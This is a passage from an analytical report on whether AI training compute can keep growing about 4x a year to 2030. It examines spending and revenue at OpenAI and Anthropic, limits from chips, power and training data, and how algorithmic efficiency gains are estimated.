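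Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* records another underestimate. Its author had expected horizons on software tasks with easily checked results to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now puts the ratio at around 20. The difference equals 2.3 doublings, or between 8 and 16 months of progress at the rates METR has measured. The error came from misjudging how much the kind of task matters, rather than from misjudging the shape of the curve.

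## Investment and revenue as premises of compute growth

A projection that extends the growth of training compute to 2030 assumes that someone will keep paying for it. The cost is simple to calculate, but whether anyone pays it depends on AI companies' revenue and on how long investors and lenders will fund them before that revenue arrives.

### The spending identity

The compute in a training run depends on how much the developer's hardware cost, how much computation each dollar of hardware delivers per second, what share of the hardware the run gets, and how long it lasts. Growth rates multiply, so

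growth in compute per run = growth in spending × growth in computation per dollar × growth in the run's share × growth in run length

If the share and the run length stay the same and hardware improves 1.4x a year, spending has to grow 4 / 1.4 ≈ 2.9x a year for compute per run to grow 4x a year. Over four years, spending would have to grow about 67-fold.

The 1.4x is a reasonable middle value. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report Google DeepMind commissioned, gives a long-run average of 1.3x. It also notes that Nvidia's B100, which came a year and a half after the H100, had about 1.7 times the performance at a similar price, which works out to 1.4x a year. Epoch AI's estimate for the period since 2023 is 1.49x.

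| Computation per dollar, growth per year | Spending growth needed for 4x compute | Over four years | Over four years, for 5x compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 3.1x a year | 90-fold | 219-fold |
| 1.4x | 2.9x a year | 67-fold | 163-fold |
| 1.49x | 2.7x a year | 52-fold | 127-fold |

These rates describe the purchase price of chips, but OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent them, and rents also depend on how scarce chips are. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. After that rise, a developer that kept renting the same kind of chip would have had to spend 5.2 times as much to get four times the compute.

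*AI in 2030* finds that the hardware cost of leading clusters grew only 1.9x a year, so longer runs, fuller use of each cluster and faster number formats must have supplied much of the past growth in compute per run. Run length can't contribute much more, because rivals with newer chips and methods would overtake a developer that trained one model for years. If all three sources ran out, spending on clusters would have to grow 3.1x a year instead of 1.9x to keep compute per run growing 4x a year.

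The share of compute spending that goes to training could rise or fall. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI. *AI in 2030* expects developers to expand training and inference compute together, because they can trade one for the other and very lopsided splits are wasteful. In its example, a developer that uses 100 units of compute for inference and one for training could get equally good output from ten units of each, which is about a fifth of the total compute.

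The identity can be applied to a single training run or to a company's total compute, and the spending required is very different. Renting the compute for a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $140 million, and four more years of 4x growth would raise that 67-fold, to $9.3 billion. That is less than Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026, so Anthropic could pay for it by moving money within its present budget. Its total compute, which also covers experiments and customers, costs about $40 billion a year. A 67-fold increase would take that to $2.7 trillion a year, more than reallocation could cover.

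### The 2018 trend

*AI and Compute*, published at OpenAI in 2018 by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, found an earlier and steeper trend. Compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is 11.5x a year. With hardware improving 1.4x a year, spending would have had to grow 8.2x a year to sustain that trend. If the largest run cost $10 million in 2018, the largest run would have cost $46 billion in 2022 and about $26 trillion in 2025, close to the annual output of the United States. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in 2022 that the trend was unsustainable, largely because of cost.

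The cost argument was right that compute could not keep growing 11.5x a year. Growth has instead been 4x to 5x a year, which means a doubling every five to six months. Over eight years, growth of 4.5x a year multiplies compute by about 170,000, while 11.5x a year multiplies it by about 300 million. But a cost argument of this kind can only rule out a growth rate and can't predict the rate that will replace it. Anyone who concluded in 2018 that scaling was nearly over would have failed to anticipate most of the growth that followed.

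Part of the difference comes from the choice of models, not from a slowdown. Epoch AI's 4x to 5x figure goes back to 2010, so it covers the same years as OpenAI's chart.

### What revenue could justify

*AI in 2030* puts the hardware cost of the largest training runs of 2030 at about $200 billion. It answers the objection that nobody would spend so much by pointing out that AI developers' revenue had been tripling every year. If that continued, revenue would pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, and developers would have clear evidence at each stage of the value of their investments. If AI raised productivity across the whole economy, it would be worth trillions.

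If revenue grows 3x a year and spending on compute grows 2.9x, compute takes a nearly constant share of revenue. The argument is still a projection, and it depends on revenue continuing to triple every year.

So far revenue has done better than that. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The total grew 3.1x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

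Annualised revenue is an estimate, and sometimes a poor one. In October 2026 OpenAI put its own at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). Revenue for a completed quarter is better evidence. Anthropic's third-quarter figure comes from its amended share prospectus, which *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) summarises. OpenAI's comes from an unnamed person familiar with the figures, whom Bloomberg quotes in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

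| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Growth on a year earlier | 12x | Nearly 3x |
| Operating loss in the quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Compute spending | Nearly $10 billion in the quarter | $50 billion planned for 2026, triple the 2025 figure |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue levels are not strictly comparable. When a customer buys access through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

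Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, but 47% a quarter still compounds to 4.7x a year, well above the 3x needed for the argument to hold.

You and Bye are unsure how long this can last. Coding agents may have become good enough in late 2025 to set off a single burst of sales, as ChatGPT did in 2023, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold before slowing to 3x the next year. Or each new level of capability may create its own wave of customers. Tripling every year would take the two companies' revenue from $105 billion to $8.5 trillion by August 2030, and two years later it would be nearly as large as today's world economy. So the assumption can hold until 2030 only if AI has become a substantial part of the economy by then.

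Revenue and compute growth also partly depend on each other, because better models bring in revenue, revenue buys compute, and compute helps make better models. If something other than revenue slowed compute growth, revenue growth might slow too, so the revenue trend isn't independent support for the compute trend.

### The money that comes first

Developers need computing capacity before they can earn revenue from it, and large technology companies build much of that capacity. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. Their guidance for the full year totals $720–740 billion, with Amazon the largest at $220 billion. They had spent about $515 billion by the end of September, so the guidance implies $205–225 billion in the fourth quarter, roughly the same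 as in the third.

From 2024 to 2026 the four companies' spending grew about 1.7x a year on these figures, and Nvidia's AI sales have grown at about the same rate since their jump in 2023. Both rates are far below 2.9x. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster by taking a larger share of the world's chips. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* argues that once they have most of those chips, compute growth of 4x a year would require the world's capital expenditure on AI to more than double every year. That expenditure may be $1 trillion in 2027. Doubling every year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, several times what the world could plausibly spend unless AI were already greatly speeding up economic growth.

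Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports an estimate from June 2026 that capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. After that, the companies would have to borrow, sell shares or draw down savings to sustain that spending.

Share prices give some idea of what investors expect. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030, with 40–50% left after the direct costs of providing its services. In November, Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering at $83 a share. The offering raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026).

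If the revenue needed to justify a valuation rises in proportion to it, the new price implies revenue of $540–700 billion in 2030. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so it would have to grow 1.7x to 1.8x a year. That is an extraordinary rate for a company of this size, but far below the 2.9x in the compute projection. Anthropic already spends nearly 60% of its revenue on compute. If its compute spending grew 2.9x a year and its revenue 1.8x, spending would exceed revenue in little more than a year. Investors who bought at $83 could therefore do well even if the compute projection proved wrong.

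### Scaling in steps

Epoch AI argues in an essay that investment will slow even if investors remain optimistic. Nobody knows how much revenue a thousandfold increase in compute would generate, and an overestimate would be ruinous. When OpenAI CEO Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Investors are more likely to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase and see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next one.

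Each of these steps takes longer than the last, because larger investments run into slower kinds of construction.

| What the investment requires | Compute investment | Time from plan to use |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
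| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

If investors wait for the results of each tenfold increase in spending before funding the next, spending grows by a factor of 10^(1/L) a year, where L is the number of years between increases. A two-year wait allows growth of 3.2x a year, and a wait of four and a half years allows 1.7x. To sustain 2.9x, the wait can't be much longer than two years. The essay estimates that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but the longer waits would delay that to about 2035.

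The essay includes some good objections to its own argument. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, although construction typically takes one to two years. Investors might also learn to predict returns from test results instead of waiting for sales. And the delay applies to a company's whole stock of compute, so a developer could keep enlarging its biggest runs for another year or two by giving them a larger share of that compute.

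Events since then mostly favour the objections. OpenAI's compute spending was on course to triple in 2026, faster than the 2.2x in the essay. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, and lenders supplied much of the money before its revenue rose sharply. The lenders did pay in steps, but on one large loan each of the roughly 16 payments depends on the delivery of equipment rather than on Anthropic's sales.

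Shareholders seem to be more selective. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened because of its heavy spending on compute, while Anthropic had gained a reputation for discipline. The hardest test of the argument is also still ahead, because the slowest steps in the table haven't happened yet.

### Is spending outrunning returns?

OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was larger than its revenue. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, as computing costs jumped. Price cuts and discounts also reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

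Both companies have meanwhile promised to spend much more. Anthropic's commitments come to $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150–175 billion of expected compute payments outside that total. Whether the commitments look reckless or manageable depends almost entirely on the assumed growth rate. They equal 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, but just over two years if revenue tripled every year.

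Much of the unease is about suppliers that help finance their own customers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how this works at Anthropic. Investors have agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy racks of Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loan. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits from the sale of the chips, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. Google similarly backs the rent on five data centres that other companies are building for Anthropic with $15.2 billion of loans.

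If demand for AI fell, Anthropic might miss payments just as second-hand chips were losing value. Broadcom would then lose a major customer and owe money to that customer's lenders. Guarantees also make chip sales weaker evidence of demand, because some sales might not happen without the seller's backing.

Epoch AI's case study concludes that financing probably won't be the immediate limit on compute. Outside investors, not Broadcom, provided the cash. They also lent $4.5 billion without a guarantee, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part. The guarantee explains only part of that difference, because the unguaranteed lenders are also repaid last.

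This is good evidence that Anthropic could raise tens of billions of dollars while it was still fairly small. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of its commitments, because the two sets of loans total less than 6% of them and guarantees cover most of the larger set. In a panel summary, The Information takes the opposite view, that capital rather than compute is becoming the main bottleneck, with a possible bill of nearly $7 trillion by 2030. The panellists came from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips and are far smaller than Google or Amazon, so they may reach the limits of their credit sooner.

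The losses can also be read more favourably. Anthropic blames its loss mainly on compute bought at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and on a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Excluding that charge and share-based pay, its operating margin was 15%. A company that pays extra for scarce chips has more demand than it can meet. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) similarly estimated that demand for AI output was growing about 10x a year, while the capacity to produce it was growing 3x to 4x. OpenAI's loss is harder to explain away, but it grew only 8% in a quarter when revenue grew nearly 50%.

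Defenders of the companies can add that a developer could cut its losses within months by moving chips from research to paying customers. PitchBook estimates that Anthropic kept about 44% of its second-quarter revenue after direct costs, so serving more customers would reduce losses as long as demand held up. This is a fair answer to predictions of bankruptcy, but it does not support the compute projection, because it would leave fewer chips for training.

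On balance, the figures for 2026 support another year or two of rapid growth in the leading developers' compute, but not four years of 4x growth in total compute. That would require revenue to keep tripling and the technology companies to spend several times what they now plan.

### Signposts

Several published figures would give early warning that the premise was failing.

| Signpost | Latest figure | What would count against the premise |
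|---|---|---|
| Quarterly revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI | 47% and nearly 50% | Less than 30% for several quarters, since 30% compounds to 2.9x a year |
| Capital expenditure of the four largest spenders | $720–740 billion in 2026 | Plans for 2027 below about $1.24 trillion, which would mean growth of less than 70% |
| Interest on debt without a supplier's guarantee | 8.5% | Much higher rates, or no willing lenders |
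| Hourly rent of AI chips | Up about 30% in early 2026 | A fall too steep for better chips to explain |
| Research's share of Anthropic's compute spending | About 60% in 2025 | A lasting shift towards serving customers |

Some of the thresholds are harder to meet than others. Capital expenditure growth of 70% would only continue the present trend, and it supports 4x compute growth at the leading developers only while they can keep increasing their share of the available chips. A cut in spending plans may also reflect supply delays rather than less willingness to pay. Microsoft lowered its 2026 figure by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

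Capital expenditure is quite predictable over short periods. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected that the companies would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and they spent $156.1 billion. A miss of 10% or 20% on such a projection would be worth taking seriously.

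## Chips, electric power and training data as limits

A developer with enough money still needs chips, electricity to run them and data to train on. In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether supplies of all three would let training compute keep growing about 4x a year until 2030. The largest runs then took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and six more years of 4x growth would bring them to 2 × 10^29. Epoch AI concluded that a run of that size would probably be feasible, a finding that the *International AI Safety Report* also uses. Two years later, enough evidence exists to check several of the study's assumptions.

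### Four ceilings

Epoch AI estimated the supply of chips, electric power and training data in 2030 and calculated the largest training run each would allow. It treated latency, the time chips spend waiting for signals and for one another, as a fourth limit. It expressed chip supply in H100 equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
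|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Fixed by network delays | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The power calculation starts from the training run for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 4 × 10^25 FLOP and needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to halve the energy needed, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power requirement by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

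The study projected that US data centre capacity would grow 15% a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI, and the company with the most power might use 8 GW of that for one training run. That would be enough, but the 30 GW is the difference between two much larger numbers, so it is sensitive to the assumed growth rate. If capacity grew 10% a year instead, AI would get about 12 GW and the largest run about 3 GW, half of what it needs.

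Epoch AI assumed that chip production would grow 30–100% a year. It expected the rate to depend on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and on CoWoS, a process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses to package processor and memory together. In the median case, one training run could use the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips and reach 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

Latency limits the size of a training run because the model's weights are updated after each batch of data, so batches have to run in sequence. If a developer trained one model across data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, each synchronisation would take 110 milliseconds, allowing about 240 million updates in 300 days. With 60 million tokens in each batch, a figure based on speculation about GPT-4, the run could reach about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Delays between chips inside a data centre impose a tighter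 limit, but even the lowest estimate of that limit is 15 times the 2030 target.

Epoch AI expected power to bind first, followed by chips. Data was the most uncertain constraint, with a range of more than 3,000-fold.

### What "feasible" leaves out

The study covered what would be technically possible and excluded willingness to pay. Epoch AI's later report *AI in 2030* states that exponential growth "will likely continue to 2030 across all key trends", but supports this by arguing that continued growth is "feasible". A training run is feasible if some developer could assemble the inputs, but it is likely only if a developer will also choose to pay for them and use them on a single run.

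The largest known training run, Grok 4's, used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Reaching 2 × 10^29 FLOP in the four years to the end of 2030 would take growth of 4.5x a year from that level, or 6.7x a year from 10^26 FLOP, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not reach. The need for such fast growth does not lower the physical limits, but it makes a run near them less likely.

### Power since 2024

AI data centres worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The record capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the record would rise from 1.1 GW, the size of Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, to 5 GW in under two years. The study's limit of 5 GW for one campus in 2030 therefore looks cautious if the trend lasts.

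Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) argues that power shortages will delay US data centres by months rather than years. It projects that AI will need 30–80 GW in the United States by 2030 and tests whether the country could supply 100 GW. Two of the three largest gas turbine makers plan to build more than 200 GW of turbines by 2030, though for all kinds of customers in many countries. Solar installations at the 2024 rate would add 200 GW in five years, but only about 40 GW would be dependable enough for data centres. Spare capacity on the existing grid could supply a further 76 GW if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, by using less power at times of peak demand.

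These figures describe potential supply, and AI companies would have to compete for it. Epoch AI admits that nobody has tried such flexible demand on close to this scale. The cost argument is stronger. Chips cost roughly ten times as much as power in a leading data centre, so a developer that can afford the chips can pay extra for electricity.

However, paying more does not always speed up delivery. Anthropic expects the US AI industry to need at least 50 GW by 2028 and calls this "a significant challenge". Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the US has enough electricity but struggles to get it to data centres. In 2024 Epoch AI wrote that new electrical transformers could take up to two years to arrive. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* now puts the wait at four or five years, and reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of US data centre capacity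 planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation.

Missed plans are weaker evidence than completed sites, since the plans may have been unrealistic. So far, the growth in completed sites favours Epoch AI's view. OpenAI's Stargate programme will be a good test. It had 0.3 GW running in April 2026, and Epoch AI projects more than 9 GW by 2029. On-site gas turbines can replace a grid connection for some of these projects, but a transformer shortage lasting until 2029 would suggest delays of years rather than months.

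### Packaging, then memory, then processors

Chip production has grown faster than the middle of the study's range. Epoch AI puts growth in the computing power sold at 2.5x a year. If each chip improved 44% a year, as the study assumed, the number of chips grew about 74% a year.

Packaging capacity expanded especially fast. TSMC had planned to increase its CoWoS packaging capacity by 60% a year. According to estimates collected by Epoch AI, capacity rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, an increase of nearly 90%. Even so, four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025.

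By then memory had become the tighter constraint. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, with all three major suppliers effectively sold out. One cause is that newer chips carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 for the H200, so replacing H200s with the same number of B300s takes about twice as much memory. Memory's share of component costs rose from about half at the start of 2024 to two-thirds by the end of 2025.

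The study was right that processor wafers would not be the main limit at first. The four designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced wafers in 2025, and they could outbid phone makers for more. But supply is tightening. In July, TSMC's chief executive called packaging capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). According to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026), TSMC was short of both packaging and its most advanced processor capacity by September.

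New factories will take time to add capacity. According to *台积电法说会*, 张's account of TSMC's October earnings call, the company has about 25 projects under construction. A plant in Arizona should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, and another in Tainan in the first half of 2028. If the number of AI chips kept growing 74% a year while output of advanced wafers grew 15%, AI would need half of those wafers by about 2029. The 15% is an assumption from within the study's range. TSMC could exceed that rate by investing more, but analysts on average forecast 2027 capital spending of $75 billion, only about 20% above this year's plan.

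### How much public text exists

The total amount of text on the internet is known only from estimates. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimates that the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, holds about 500 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed. The estimate is about 100 trillion for only the collections already compiled, such as Common Crawl, and up to 3,000 trillion with private data included.

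To convert tokens into compute, the study uses the 2022 scaling law known as Chinchilla, under which a developer gets the best result from a given amount of compute by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. Since training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens,

training compute ≈ 6 × (tokens / 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

For 500 trillion tokens this gives 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP, close to the study's figure of 8 × 10^28. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens, more than the whole indexed web contains. Compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, so the thirtyfold range in the stock becomes a 900-fold range in compute.

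*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) projects that training sets will match the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, and *AI in 2030* found that datasets had been growing 2.7x a year. If that growth continued from mid-2024, training sets would reach 100 trillion tokens in mid-2026, 500 trillion in early 2028 and 3,000 trillion in late 2029. At that rate, the thirtyfold uncertainty about the stock changes the date of exhaustion by less than three and a half years.

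The projected date also depends on how fast datasets grow. Under the Chinchilla rule, if compute grows 4x a year, datasets need only double each year, which postpones the 500-trillion date to about mid-2029. Datasets grew faster than that partly because developers "overtrain" models, which means training a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends so that it costs less to run. Villalobos and colleagues expect data to run out slightly earlier if overtraining continues.

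In late 2026, the quantity of text does not seem to limit most leading training runs. A pretraining run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or 45 trillion at 120. Good text is much scarcer. The filtering used to build FineWeb, a collection of web pages, removed about 85% of the tokens, and the same filtering would reduce a stock of 500 trillion tokens to 75 trillion.

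### Substitutes for new text

The table lists the inputs to the data ceiling, from those with the best evidence to those with the least.

| Input | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known training set in 2024 | 15 trillion tokens | Disclosed datasets |
| Text that a strict filter removes | About 85% for FineWeb | Recorded for one collection, assumed for the rest |
| Text on the indexed web | 500 trillion tokens | Estimate |
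| Images and seconds of video online | About 10 trillion of each | Rough estimate |
| Text tokens equivalent to one image or second of video | 22, with a range of 2 to 290 | "Extremely rough guess" |
| Useful passes through the same data | Up to 10 | Assumption |

Repeating data is the simplest substitute for new data, and the study's highest estimate depends heavily on it. That estimate starts with 2 quadrillion text tokens and 4 quadrillion from images and video. It doubles the total to allow for growth by 2030, then removes 80% for poor quality, leaving 2.4 quadrillion. Ten passes through the data bring the effective total to more than 20 quadrillion, assuming the tenth pass is about as useful as the first. With a single pass, the compute ceiling would be a hundred times lower.

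Images and video could add a lot of training data, though the study seems to overstate how much. Its central figures imply about 440 trillion extra tokens, which would nearly double the text stock and allow training runs about 3.5 times as large. The study gives a tenfold increase in run size, which would require images and video each to supply as much data as text does. Audio would add only 50 to 100 trillion tokens. There has been little research on how well learning transfers between media, so it is also unclear whether any of this data would make a model better at reasoning or writing code.

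Synthetic data, meaning data that AI models generate, could remove the limit on training data, but generating it takes compute. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its current one. Epoch AI found that letting a model reason step by step uses about ten times as much compute per answer and raises quality as much as ten times the training compute would. If the current model has N parameters, generating each token this way takes about 2 × 10 × N = 20N operations. The new model has about 3.2 times as many parameters, so training it on that token takes about 6 × 3.2 × N = 19N operations. Generating the data therefore roughly doubles the total compute needed, which is a six-month delay if compute grows 4x a year.

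Epoch AI called this calculation very speculative and, as of 2024, had not seen the method work at scale in frontier pretraining. A model trained mostly on AI output can also get worse, a failure known as model collapse. Filtering that output helps only as far as the developer can tell good answers from bad ones.

That condition is easiest to meet in reinforcement learning on code and mathematics, where people need to supply problems and automatic checkers instead of complete texts. A million problems with 100 attempts each and 10,000 tokens per attempt would produce a trillion tokens. The attempts overlap a great deal, so these tokens are probably less useful than a trillion tokens of varied human writing. *AI in 2030* nevertheless predicts that this kind of training will let compute keep growing even if human-provided data grows much more slowly. Good problems would then be the scarce input,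 especially in fields where no program can check the answer.

### Training and customers on the same chips

A developer can use a chip to train models or to run them for customers. To estimate the split in 2030, Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed that a developer would use as much compute to run last year's models as it had used to train them. With training compute growing 4x a year, training the new models would then take four times as much compute as running the old ones, or 80% of the total.

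According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development and half for customers in 2025, and research had taken a larger share the year before. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments instead of final training runs.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how much text the world's chips could produce. It modelled Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, running on all 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. It then corrected its calculations using 111 real test runs. Customers' demand has been growing much faster than this method allows for.

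The number of tokens the chips could produce depends on how much text the model has to read before it responds. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, they could produce 20 billion output tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, as in a long coding session, they could produce only 500 million. Capacity was growing about 3.4x a year.

Demand is harder to measure. Google's token traffic and an outside estimate for all providers had both grown about 10x in a year. Epoch AI also applied the usage reported at Apple and Meta to every software engineer who uses AI daily, which gave 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips could meet even the upper figure for short requests, but not for the longest ones. If demand grows 10x a year and capacity grows 3.4x, a fivefold surplus disappears in about 18 months.

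Epoch AI doesn't know how much of this traffic goes to small, cheap models, and higher prices would reduce demand. Supply may also be growing faster than Epoch AI thought in May. In November it found that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6x in a year, while computing power grew 2.6x. Even 4.6x is well short of 10x, and companies have been rationing computing power. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic tightened usage limits at peak hours and that OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as use of its coding assistant surged.

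Such shortages give a company a reason to move chips from research to serving customers. If its total compute grows 4x in a year but the share used for research falls from 50% to 35%, research compute grows only 2.8x. The extra revenue can pay for more chips later, but while manufacturers are sold out, more chips for one company mostly means fewer for others.

The share of chips that goes to a single run affects the 2030 target more than any shortage so far. The 2024 study assumed that one run could use about 26% of the world's AI chips, based mainly on how many Google owned. But Epoch AI later noted that about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and *AI in 2030* found that a frontier run used about 2.5% of the world total. On the study's assumptions, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs about 20 million H100 equivalents, roughly as many as manufacturers had sold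 by the end of 2025. To make that run possible by the end of 2030, the world's stock of chips would have to grow 1.3x a year if one run could use 26% of it, or 2.1x a year if one run could use 2.5%. Recent growth exceeds both rates, but the higher one leaves little room for a slowdown in chip production or a further shift of chips towards customers.

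## How algorithmic efficiency is measured and why estimates differ

Chips, power and data limit how much compute a developer can use. How capable a model the developer can train with that compute depends on algorithmic efficiency. Analysts infer this efficiency by comparing how much compute newer and older methods need to reach the same performance.

Real models can rarely be compared cleanly, because they differ in size, data and developer, and often haven't been evaluated on the same tests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects published estimates of efficiency gains in pretraining, which range from about 1.1x to 300x a year when their error margins are included.

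### Adding the date to a scaling law

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They compared the models' losses on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, a standard set of texts, and started from the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training set were, and A, B, α and β are constants. More parameters shrink the second term, and more data shrinks the third.

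To account for algorithmic progress, they replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow by a fixed percentage each year. A model with 100 million parameters might then be treated as equivalent to a 200-million-parameter model from two years earlier. They fitted the growth rates to the recorded losses. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, the two growth rates add. If effective size and effective data each doubled every 16.8 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

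The estimated halving time for the compute needed to reach a given loss was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7x reduction per year, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives nearly the same range, 2x to 6x, and attributes it to a 2024 study.

The main weakness of the fit is that newer models also used more compute, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better algorithms on loss from the effect of more compute. The fit also assumes that every developer in a given year had equally good methods. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate of progress might be up to nine times slower. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, called this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

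The fit also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues tested about 90 versions of their model, including three in which the scaling exponents could change. Those three predicted held-out results nearly as well as the chosen version, so the data did not establish whether the proportion saved depends on the size of the run.

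### Comparing index scores with compute

In 2025, Ho and colleagues replaced loss with scores on their capability index. They assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the value of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, because Meta trained the models within a family in the same way but with different amounts of compute. The average was 0.168. They then calculated b for the leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of

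e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 a year

The leading models gained about 0.55 index units a year. On these figures, 0.30 of that came from better algorithms and data, and 0.25 came from compute growth of about 4.5x a year.

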